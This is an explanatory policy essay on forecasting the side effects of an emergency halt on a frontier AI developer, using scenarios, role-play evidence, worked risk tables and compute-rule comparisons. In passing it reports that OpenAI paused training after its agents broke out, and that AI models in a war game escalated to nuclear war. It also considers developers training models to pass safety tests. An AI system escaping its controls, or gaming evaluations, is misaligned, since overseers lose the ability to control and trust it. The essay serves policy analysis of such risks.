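In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and each checks that the other has done so. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, told Lawfare that the scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction. It assumes that the government does what he and his co-authors advise.

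In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, but the race continues. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates disagree about whether the United States should race through the period when AI improves itself. Those in favor of racing must decide whether to slow down at least a little for safety, and refusing to do so leads to Plan D, the default. Those against it look for a deal with China, and Plan A is the scenario's recommended deal. Under Plan A, companies would be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*. The scenario also includes Plan S, a stricter option that some supporters hope would gain more than 25 years.

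Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". He argues that many plans prove unworkable once somebody traces step by step what would happen. It also led him to a fault in his own plan, though only after publication. Almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* until the deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks serious domestic rules would more realistically come first and would make a deal more likely. If so, an American emergency stop could help bring about an agreement years later, even if China ignored the stop at the time.

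Critics in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement mostly objected to what the slowdown would allow to continue. One wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, arguing that researchers would probably discover and publish a much more efficient training method, after which limits on large data centres would achieve little. The project replied that the plan is already meant to slow progress in methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments from each running a secret project if only they knew of the discovery.

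A different critic would restrict the supply of chips tightly and let methods improve. The plan in *AI 2040* instead holds back new methods while compute keeps growing, so a leaked breakthrough could spread while a lot of computing capacity sits idle, which is another form of the overhang problem. The problem would be much smaller after a 45-day order, but a planner can easily test it by having the facilitator announce a new training method halfway through the halt.

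### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

The main evidence that games can predict decisions in conflicts comes from experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and a list of possible decisions for each. Game theorists chose the real decision 37% of the time, and people using only their own judgement did so 28% of the time. When groups of participants, mostly students, acted out the conflicts, they reached the real decision in 64% of 158 role-plays.

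Some commentators suggested that these conflicts might not have suited game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the types that game theorists prefer and kept the five earlier ones in which the parties interacted. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
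|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment decision at a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
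| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best on all eight conflicts. If it had been no better than the game theorists, the chance of beating them on all eight would have been 1 in 256. Combining the role-plays of each conflict gave the right answer for seven of the eight. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40% of the time.

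Acting out the conflict seems to matter more than imagining the other side's view. In an experiment Green and Armstrong published in 2011, people only thought carefully about each party's role. Novices were right 33% of the time and experts 31%, barely better than guessing. Experts who compared a conflict with similar past ones were right about 45% of the time, which supports starting a forecast from a precedent such as the June suspension. The game theorists' poor results are another reason not to take forecasts directly from race models.

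There are good reasons not to expect 62% from a game about an emergency stop:

- Players in the experiments chose from a short list of decisions. Nobody has such a list for a stop, and finding the missing entries is part of the purpose.
- Armstrong's review found that role-play works best when two parties face a large change. A stop is certainly a large change, but it involves at least six parties and lasts for months.
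- Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many people played them.
- Somebody wrote at least some of the descriptions after the conflict had ended, and may have unconsciously chosen details that pointed to the outcome. This would have helped every method, but perhaps not equally.

The game theorists also usually spent less than 40 minutes on each forecast, although those who took longer did no better. Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the design, if anything, favoured game theory. But he had developed this use of role-play and supplied three of the conflicts, and no independent team seems to have run a comparable test. Role-play probably predicts a rival's decision better than a meeting does, but it is unclear by how much.

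Students did well in Green's research, so planners don't need former cabinet secretaries for every game. They could ask officials to check the roles and the law, then run the game ten times with graduate students who understand AI.

### Common faults

Players often give designers what they seem to want. If a group that campaigns for a pause invites them, they will have a fair idea of which outcome it prefers. The game's rules can also steer players without anybody noticing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes war games in which AI models played two hostile states. The models avoided nuclear escalation in the first two versions, even after the designers gave one side new tactical weapons. The designers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear war. In a game about a stop, telling the rival to "win the race" could decide the result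 before play begins. It would help to have a neutral facilitator and to let players on both sides of the argument check the role sheets.

Running too few games is just as common, because games are expensive and senior people have little time. If a move has a 20% chance of occurring in any one game, two games will miss it 64% of the time and ten games only 11%. Comparisons between games are even less reliable. Suppose the rival pauses in half of all games, whether or not the Secretary publishes the order. A game with publication and a game without it will still differ half the time, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of publication. It takes many pairs of games to show that a condition matters, though a single pair can suggest it.

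It is easy to mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone. A scenario with five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has only a 17% chance of happening as written.

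How often an event appears in a set of scenarios doesn't show how likely it is. The European think tank CFG built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and reduced them to about ten types. It left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG said it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the safer worlds are unlikely. That is a sound way to prepare for trouble, but a reader who counted the scenarios would conclude that misuse was almost certain.

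Planners can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a result because it seems absurd. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its remaining state electricity generator, and executives at the power company Contact Energy role-played the managers of the competing firms to see how the market would behave. They ignored the result because it was so different from what they believed. One of them later told Green that the game had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

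## Combine the estimates and compare them with not stopping

A rehearsal can reveal a response that nobody had listed, but to decide whether to go ahead, officials need to combine the separate estimates and compare the result with the baseline.

### Forecast the world without the stop first

It is best to write the baseline, in which development continues, before anyone becomes attached to a view of the stop. Continuing also has second-order consequences. Rivals hurry to match each new model, people such as Jacob Coxon resign because nobody is slowing down, and there can be a backlash. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally.

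The developer might stop even in the baseline, where no order is given. If there is a 25% chance that it would have halted the same work that week anyway, an order makes a difference only in the other 75% of cases, so its expected benefits and harms both shrink by a quarter.

People who disagree about a stop often disagree about this baseline. Amodei, who rejects a pause, thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. The AI Futures Project thinks that would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. If both sides filled in the worksheet, they would differ on the first line, before reaching any question about rivals or staff.

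The direct benefit of a stop also depends on what work continues during it, so a six-week halt in training may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Anthropic's recent delay of at least six weeks applied only to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if it did this for every model, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

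Forecasters can also easily mistake a direct benefit for a net one. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, one pacing rule leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Under this rule, the developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path, with any spare compute still going to safety. The model represents rivals only by limiting the delay to 12 months, so forecasters still have to subtract the added risk of rivals' responses from the 67-point improvement.

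### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Officials are considering a 90-day halt at one leading developer. They estimate that the chance of a catastrophe over the next three years is 10% without the halt, and would be 8% with it if nobody responded to the halt. The halt would therefore directly reduce the risk by 2 percentage points.

They then list the responses. For each one, they estimate the chance that the halt causes it and how many points it would add to the risk. Multiplying the two gives the expected increase in risk from that response.

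| Response | Chance | Risk added if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain ground | 50% | 1.0 points | 0.50 |
| Overseers lose access | 30% | 1.5 points | 0.45 |
| Development catches up too fast after the halt | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.20 |
| A backlash blocks later safeguards | 25% | 1.2 points | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.45 |

If $A$ is the risk averted directly, $p_i$ the chance of each response and $c_i$ its size, then

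$$\text{net gain} = A - \sum_i p_i c_i = 2 - 1.45 = 0.55$$

The halt lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.45%, so it is worth ordering, but its second-order effects cancel about three quarters of its benefit. If the order itself bars outside evaluators from the building, lost oversight becomes certain and adds 1.5 percentage points of risk instead of 0.45. This raises the total risk added by second-order effects to 2.5 points, and the halt then increases the risk of catastrophe to 10.5%.

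Resignations have no separate row because most of the researchers who left would join rivals, and the estimate for rivals already includes them. Counting them twice would exaggerate the harm from stopping. A forecaster can easily make this mistake when different people prepared the estimates.

The table also lists only harmful responses. Helpful ones should be included as negative values. If there is a 20% chance that the halt leads a rival to find and fix the same fault in its own model, and the fix would remove 1 point of risk, the expected added risk falls to 1.25 points and the net gain rises to 0.75.

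Some effects, such as a clinic losing its triage tool for three months, don't convert sensibly into catastrophe risk and should go in a separate column. Gan treats the loss to customers this way. The rule that leaves an 8% risk gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and Gan doesn't convert one figure into the other. Officials then have to judge openly whether the gain in safety is worth the loss.

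### When one response makes another likelier

Responses to a stop share causes, so many of them can happen at once. Similarly, an insurer expects the same average payout on 1,000 houses whether they are scattered across a country or all in one valley, but only the houses in the valley can all flood on the same night.

One such cause is whether the developer fights the order. A developer that fights will probably shut evaluators out on its lawyers' advice, and its lobbyists will stir up opposition. A long court case also makes researchers more likely to leave for a rival. The next table splits the worked example into two cases, one where the developer fights and one where it doesn't, and keeps the average chance of each response the same as before.

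| | Developer fights (25% chance) | Developer cooperates (75% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain ground | 80% | 40% |
| Overseers lose access | 90% | 10% |
| Catch-up is too fast | 40% | 40% |
| Backlash | 70% | 10% |
| Expected cost | 3.19 points | 0.87 points |
| Net effect of the halt | 1.19 points worse | 1.13 points better |

The overall average is still a gain of 0.55, but it combines a gain with a cooperative developer and a loss with a hostile one. The shared cause also makes the worst outcomes much more likely. The chance of rival gains, lost oversight and backlash all happening is 13%, compared with about 4% if the responses were independent.

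News about one response should therefore change the estimates for the others. If evaluators report that the developer has removed them, the chance that it is fighting the order rises from 25% to 75%. Rival gains and backlash also become more likely, and the expected loss rises to 3.06 points, compared with 2.5 in the earlier case, where the order itself kept the evaluators out. Overseers have lost access in both cases, but only the developer's decision to remove them is evidence of whether it is fighting the order.

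The sizes of the consequences may not simply add up either. A rival's gain is probably more dangerous if nobody can see what the rival is doing. If rival gains and lost oversight together add an extra point of harm, the expected harm rises by 0.15 when they are independent and by 0.21 when they share a cause. Other pairs partly offset each other. For example, a developer whose best researchers have left can't catch up as quickly.

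### Why a forecast "given a pause" can mislead

Instead of this process, officials might want to use a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price reflects how likely they think an event is. A conditional market takes bets on what will happen if a stated condition comes true, and refunds them if it doesn't. People could bet on whether a catastrophe will happen if there is a pause in one market, and if there isn't in another. It seems natural to pick the option with the lower estimated risk.

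Comparing what happened after pauses with what happened without them can make a helpful pause look harmful, because pauses tend to happen when something is already wrong. Similarly, people who leave home by ambulance are more likely to die that week than people who leave by taxi, because they are usually sicker or more badly hurt to begin with.

Imagine a world in which alarming evidence about a model appears 20% of the time. These numbers are invented too.

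| | How often | Chance of a pause | Catastrophe risk with a pause | Catastrophe risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

Pausing lowers the risk in both rows. But of every 100 such worlds, 14 contain a pause, and 10 of those 14 also contain alarming evidence. The risk among worlds with a pause is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.04 \times 0.04}{0.14} \approx 23\%$$

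Most worlds without a pause are calm, so the same calculation gives them a risk of about 9%. Even if both markets were perfectly accurate, pausing would appear to add nearly 14 percentage points of risk.

The effect of pausing can be estimated by comparing the risk with and without a pause across all worlds, including those where a pause would not have happened. The risk would be $0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 9.2\%$ if everyone always paused and 12% if nobody ever did, so pausing lowers it by 2.8 points on average. For an official who has already seen alarming evidence, only the top row applies, where a pause lowers the risk by 10 points.

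*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes the difference as that between observing an action and taking it. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using conditional markets. Most of the debate about this problem comes from futarchy's critics. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* distinguishes markets that only predict an event from those that help decide it. If officials paused whenever the market favoured a pause, traders would also have to guess what bad news might move the price enough to trigger one.

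### How to get closer to cause and effect

The simplest remedy is to publish the evidence before asking for the forecast. Forecasters will then know why officials might order a pause, so they will infer less from the pause itself. This works less well when some of the evidence is secret, as it could be after an incident at an AI developer.

Forecasters can also ask about each situation separately, as in the table, and then combine the answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute see causal forecasts as basically combinations of conditional ones. Including more variables makes the comparison fairer. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which would be far too much work for people but would only somewhat increase the cost of using an AI forecaster. At least one company already tries something similar,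 but no studies have tested how well this works.

The comparison should hold fixed only variables that describe the world before the decision. A stop can change how fast a rival moves, so comparing only worlds where the rival moves at the same speed removes one of the effects the forecast was meant to measure.

Choosing at random whether to pause can remove the link between pauses and bad news. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight warns that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies, and proposes committing to choose at random. Nobody should decide that way whether to halt a model that is loose on the internet. But after a minor incident, officials who can't choose between a 10-day halt and a 30-day one could pick at random. It would take many such cases to learn much, and frontier AI may not provide them.

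According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test AI forecasters. Unlike real events, a saved game can be reloaded any number of times, so researchers can change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. This should show whether an AI can tell causal questions from conditional ones, but it is a much weaker test of whether the AI understands a real institution like the Commerce Department.

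### How well forecasters have done

AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that they are usually frontier models with software that guides them through a long research process. Officials can therefore get a decent forecast in an emergency without spending weeks assembling a panel.

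A stop raises conditional questions, though, and about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on those than on ordinary questions. The experts who spoke to Alexander in November thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and wouldn't guess how AIs compared with an average smart person.

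Forecasts of AI itself have been poor. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts, including some of Todd's own, with about 18 months of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
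| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that whatever the leaders promised in 6 months was likely to take 6 to 18 months. Alexander reports that as late as this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem this year.

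Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. That miss matters for planning a stop because hacking could easily be the reason for one.

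Some forecasts have also overestimated the speed of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. A forecaster who sped up every prediction to avoid the usual mistake of expecting progress too late could overshoot.

Underestimating AI progress makes continuing look safer than it is, which counts against stopping, but it also makes rivals look slower than they are, which counts in favour. The net error could go either way, so it makes sense to run the whole calculation twice, once at the expected pace of progress and once at double that pace.

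Forecasters' success on GDP and employment is mildly encouraging, because most second-order consequences depend on how people and institutions behave. But they got those questions right by expecting little to change. To forecast the consequences of an emergency stop, they would have to predict what people do after a shock, and there is hardly any evidence that they can.

Nobody can check a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, and even then the forecast for the other branch stays unchecked. In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop on how AI policies would affect the number of leading developers. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* counted any developer whose largest training run came within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI. That precise definition is worth copying, but if no government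 adopts a policy, the forecasts conditional on it can't be scored.

### Forecasts of whether someone will pause

Live forecasts on AI pauses have covered whether a pause will happen, which is easier to settle than what it would cause. In *Labs pausing large training runs* (2024), Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training above a certain size for safety reasons. The estimated probability was 2.5% when 85 people had made a forecast, and 0.1% in October 2025.

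Those low figures were sensible for that deadline, but less than seven months after it passed, OpenAI paused its training because its agents had broken out. Anyone who had read 2.5% as "labs don't pause" and put off planning for a pause would have been unprepared.

On 10 October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei disclosed the delay in pretraining, which ran from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage in which he called it a delay and said no incident had prompted it.

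That counts as a "pause in training" only under some definitions, because Anthropic had postponed a run that had not begun, and its research continued. Forecasting questions about a stop need to specify which work must stop, for how long at minimum, and which source will be used to resolve the question. Otherwise two forecasters who expect the same events can give different estimates.

The delay also shows how hard it is to tell whether a stop caused a response. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, Nolan reported, whereas AI stocks had fallen in September when the companies called for a slowdown. But Amodei announced other costly measures in the same essay, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Investors may have liked the delay, the other measures or the attention to security, and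 we can't tell which from one day's share price.

### Choosing past cases fairly

Most of the probabilities in a combined forecast have to start from past cases, and the best-known cases are a biased sample. Suppose there have been 100 sudden stops in some field, of which 20 backfired. Writers cover 60% of those that backfired but only 10% of the rest, because a halt that ends quietly is less interesting to write about. A forecaster who reads all the coverage will find 12 stops that backfired and 8 that didn't, and conclude that stops backfire 60% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

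The bias can run the other way as well. A regulator's own history of its interventions may leave out the embarrassing ones.

Forecasters can guard against both by writing down what counts as a similar case before looking at how any of them ended. The definition might cover every order since 1970 that suddenly halted a research programme while competitors could continue. They can then collect every case that fits, including the uneventful ones. Records kept for other purposes are useful for this. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can suspend a drug trial with an order called a clinical hold, and most holds attract little attention. A random sample of holds would show how often rivals, staff and investors responded at all.

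It is also better to count each response separately than to label whole cases as successes or failures. The 1958 pause in nuclear tests ended in a surge of testing, but the two pauses in biology did not. If those three were the whole list, a cautious rule for small samples, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, would add one imaginary case of each kind:

$$\frac{1 + 1}{3 + 2} = 40\%$$

The rule gives 25% without the nuclear case and 67% with the nuclear case alone, so a forecaster who remembers only that most dramatic example will start with far too high an estimate.

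The relationship between the parties matters as much as the technology. International inspectors lost track of nuclear work in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, whereas Anthropic promised the US government access in June. An American order against an American company is more like the Anthropic case, although a stop that lasted a year might start to resemble the others. If two reasonable lists of cases give very different answers, the forecast should use the full range between them, because averaging would hide the disagreement.

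### Which estimate to improve

Officials won't have time to improve every number. The ones that deserve the effort are those that could change the decision.

Sometimes a single probability settles it. Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could each build superintelligent AI. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%, and if neither rushes, it falls to 10%. Suppose your country drops out of the race, and $q$ is the chance that the rival then holds back too. The risk is

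$$0.1q + 0.6(1 - q)$$

This is below 50% only if $q$ is above 20%. A forecaster who put $q$ at 10% would conclude that dropping out adds 5 percentage points of risk, and one who put it at 30% would conclude that it removes 5. This sum leaves out the preference in Carlsmith's example about which country wins. The forecast can also affect the outcome. Carlsmith warns that if each side announces that the other is bound to rush, both may do so, and officials should consider that before publishing a pessimistic estimate of $q$.

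When there are several responses to forecast, forecasters can ask how much knowing the answer to each question in advance would improve the decision. In the worked example, officials who knew that overseers would keep access would order the halt and gain 1 point. If they knew access would be lost, they would not order it, avoiding a loss of 0.5. On average they would gain $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$ points, compared with 0.55 without that knowledge, so knowing the answer adds 0.15 points.

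| What officials could find out | What they would do | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the halt directly averts 1 point or 3, if both are equally likely | Halt only if it averts 3 | 0.23 points |
| Whether overseers will lose access | Halt only if they keep it | 0.15 points |
| Whether there will be a backlash | Halt only if there won't | 0.09 points |
| Whether rivals will gain ground | Halt in either case | 0 |
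| Whether catch-up will be too fast | Halt in either case | 0 |

Learning more about rival gains would not change the decision in this example, because the halt is still slightly better than not stopping even if those gains are certain. Rival gains have the largest expected harm in the example and would probably take up most of the meeting in a real debate, but officials would make better use of the time by asking the testers how dangerous the model is.

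These values are calculated as if the responses were unrelated. If the responses share the cause described earlier, the most useful fact is whether the developer will fight the order. Learning it is worth 0.30 points because it bears on three responses at once. Someone could call the company's general counsel and ask, though the answer might be a bluff.

Disagreement between experts can also show where more investigation is worthwhile. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. In the example, the halt does harm if the chance of losing access is above 67%. If one expert puts that chance at 10% and another at 80%, the average is 45% and the halt appears worthwhile, even though the two estimates support opposite decisions.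 It would be worth an hour to find out why the experts disagree.

Officials may not have time for research in an emergency. If each day of waiting loses a ninetieth of the halt's 2-point benefit, they can spend about 18 days finding out whether the developer will fight the order before waiting becomes worse than halting at once. If most of the danger falls in the first week, they should order the halt before investigating.

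## Adjust the order and watch for side effects

Officials can use the forecast both to decide whether to give the order and to revise it. For most harmful responses, they can add a provision that makes the response less likely. The earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, shows how to estimate the value of such a provision.

In that example, a 90-day halt directly averted 2 points of risk and the responses to it added 1.45, for a net gain of 0.55. Suppose the order also required the developer to keep outside evaluators at work, which cut the chance of lost access from 30% to 10%. The expected risk from lost access would fall from 0.45 to 0.15 points, and the net gain would rise to 0.85.

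An exemption for safety research is harder to judge. It might persuade researchers to stay, which could cut the chance that rivals gain ground from 50% to 35% and reduce risk by 0.15 points. But if the developer passed off some of its ordinary research as safety work, the halt might directly avert only 1.8 points. Risk would then be 0.05 points higher overall than without the exemption, unless the safety research removed at least that much. Officials should make this calculation for every exception, because an order with several reasonable exceptions can end up stopping very little.

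### Four ways to slow a developer

The AI Futures Project wrote its four options for regulating the whole US industry, but an emergency order could borrow from them because the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary impose partial restrictions on a developer.

The simplest option is a full pause on improving models, with all compute serving customers. Another sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models stronger. A lag rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much milder version. A risk cap would limit each company to, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

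| Option | Side effects it lessens | What someone must check | How a company or government could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Users keep existing models, and the developer keeps its revenue | That no compute trains or improves a model | The company stockpiles training data for the restart |
| Minimum shares | The same, and some researchers keep their work | How the company divides its compute, and whether it publishes its safety work | An outside firm generates training data with the company's model and sells it back |
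| Lag | The public can see new models before the company uses them for research | Which model is helping with research, and what counts as research | The company backdates the end of training |
| Risk cap | The company gains by becoming safer, so it need not simply slow down | The assessors' estimates and the evidence behind them | The company presses for low estimates, or officials seek high ones for a company they dislike |

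Publication is meant to discourage companies from using the safety share to make their models stronger, because a company that did so would pay for all the compute and share the results with every competitor. But researchers might then avoid experiments on the company's best code, because the code would leak. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions and would start with a share of about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if the company misused all of it.

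The lag has a different weakness. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post said it would be hard to define when training ends, which matters because developers can keep adjusting a finished model. The reader also worried that abilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behave as intended.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap in principle, but the cap is the easiest option for a hostile government to abuse, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Minimum shares would apply equally to every company, and auditors could check them by counting. That is a good reason to prefer them after a California court found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticism.

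The project would start with the pause and move to the more demanding options as auditors become ready, using either the shares or the lag but not both. An emergency order could likewise halt all training on the first day, then allow a measured amount of research once auditors can see how the company uses its chips. Assessors could hardly set up a credible risk cap within 45 days.

### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

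Gan found that rules for AI trade a predictable schedule against predictable risk. Fixed shares of compute determine when each new model arrives, so the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk cap limits the monthly risk, so the delay depends on that productivity instead. In Gan's scenario, a cap designed to cause a 12-month delay causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. A rival that needs a year to catch up would be far ahead by the end of either of these longer delays.

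Gan compared the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. In some, its findings lose half their value as models improve. In others, safety research becomes more productive with stronger models, or accidentally helps to build them. Gan adjusted each rule, except the extra safety research, so that it used up one year of lead. Full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe under every assumption, and the table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off that figure.

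| Rule | Standard version | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | 59 | 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety research | 55 | 21 to 68 |
| Extra safety research at customers' expense, with no slowdown | 29 | 7 to 44 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12 | 6 to 17 |
| Risk cap | 11 | From a rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |
| Lag on research models | 7 | From a rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |

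The risk cap raises the danger in four versions and the lag in three. Both add most of their delay late, after the developer already has a dangerous model, so the developer spends longer with it. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares also raise the chance of catastrophe, by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 17 for the lag.

These results partly contradict the AI Futures Project, which wants most of the delay to come late because stronger models would then help with safety work. In Gan's comparison, the cap beats minimum shares in only two versions, and in both, safety research becomes more productive over time, with stronger models or more compute. Someone who expects this increase in productivity should find the cap more attractive.

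Gan's inputs are all judgements, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers. The most relevant comparison for an emergency order is between the two pauses. They use the same amount of lead, but the one that allows safety research does more than four times as much good in the standard version.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival that keeps racing. The chance of a catastrophe in either country is then 80% at full speed. A risk cap raises it to 97% and a lag raises it to 87%, because the rival catches up while both countries have very capable models. A version of the minimum shares lowers it to 41%. These figures rest on the strong assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes.

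### Deciding in advance when to slow AI research

In 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed an "if-then" rule for automated AI research. Officials and companies would agree beforehand which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer, including by strengthening society's defences.

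The institute does not think that current automation justifies such a slowdown. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to write the guidelines now so that nobody has to invent them in a crisis. It does not specify the thresholds, which are the hardest part. Still, such a rule would spare officials the argument over whether they were facing an emergency, which took up so much time in the European exercises.

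The institute also has five tests for any policy that work well for checking a draft order. The policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worthwhile even if the feared risks prove unlikely. It should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create powers that someone is likely to misuse. An order fails the test about cautious companies if it halts the one company honest enough to report a fault while rivals with the same fault carry on.

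### Provisions for particular responses

**Safety and security work.** The order should explicitly allow reproducing the fault, testing repairs, monitoring, and protecting the weights. If publishing everything could help attackers, auditors should check this work instead. The Institute for Progress suggests building a highly secure government computing cluster, which could hold a dangerous model while researchers study it. It cites a RAND estimate of \$37–50 million for a small one, but someone would have to build it before the emergency.

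A halt in training frees plenty of compute for this work. In a longer slowdown, officials would have to decide whose compute to take. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that taking it only from customers could cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. But once capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute, taking compute from that research would sacrifice fewer services than taking it from customers. One frontier developer's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers.

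**Staff.** An order can't force employees to stay, but it should avoid driving them out. It should not exclude foreign employees unless the danger concerns them specifically. The Secretary should ask the developer for a retention plan in the first week.

Outside evaluators' access is voluntary, so the order should give a legal right of entry to named auditors whom the government has already vetted. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed to bank examiners, who already have this right.

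**Notice and secrecy.** The Secretary can give different people different amounts of notice. The developer should get none before a halt to training, because a warning could prompt it to rush its training. A hospital that depends on the model could keep restricted access for two weeks if the danger allows it. The Secretary should announce the order and the reason on the first day, leaving out anything that would help someone exploit the fault. Full secrecy makes sense only if news of the halt would be dangerous.

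The condition for lifting the stop should be testable. For example, an independent tester might have to complete 300 varied runs in a row without seeing the fault. If the fault still appeared in 1% of runs, the model would pass this test only about 5% of the time. The developer should not see the tests beforehand, because it could train the model to pass them.

The AI Futures Project would also relax its risk cap if China sped up. A year-long order needs a clause like that, but in a 45-day order it would do little except give the developer's lobbyists a reason to circulate alarming reports about China.

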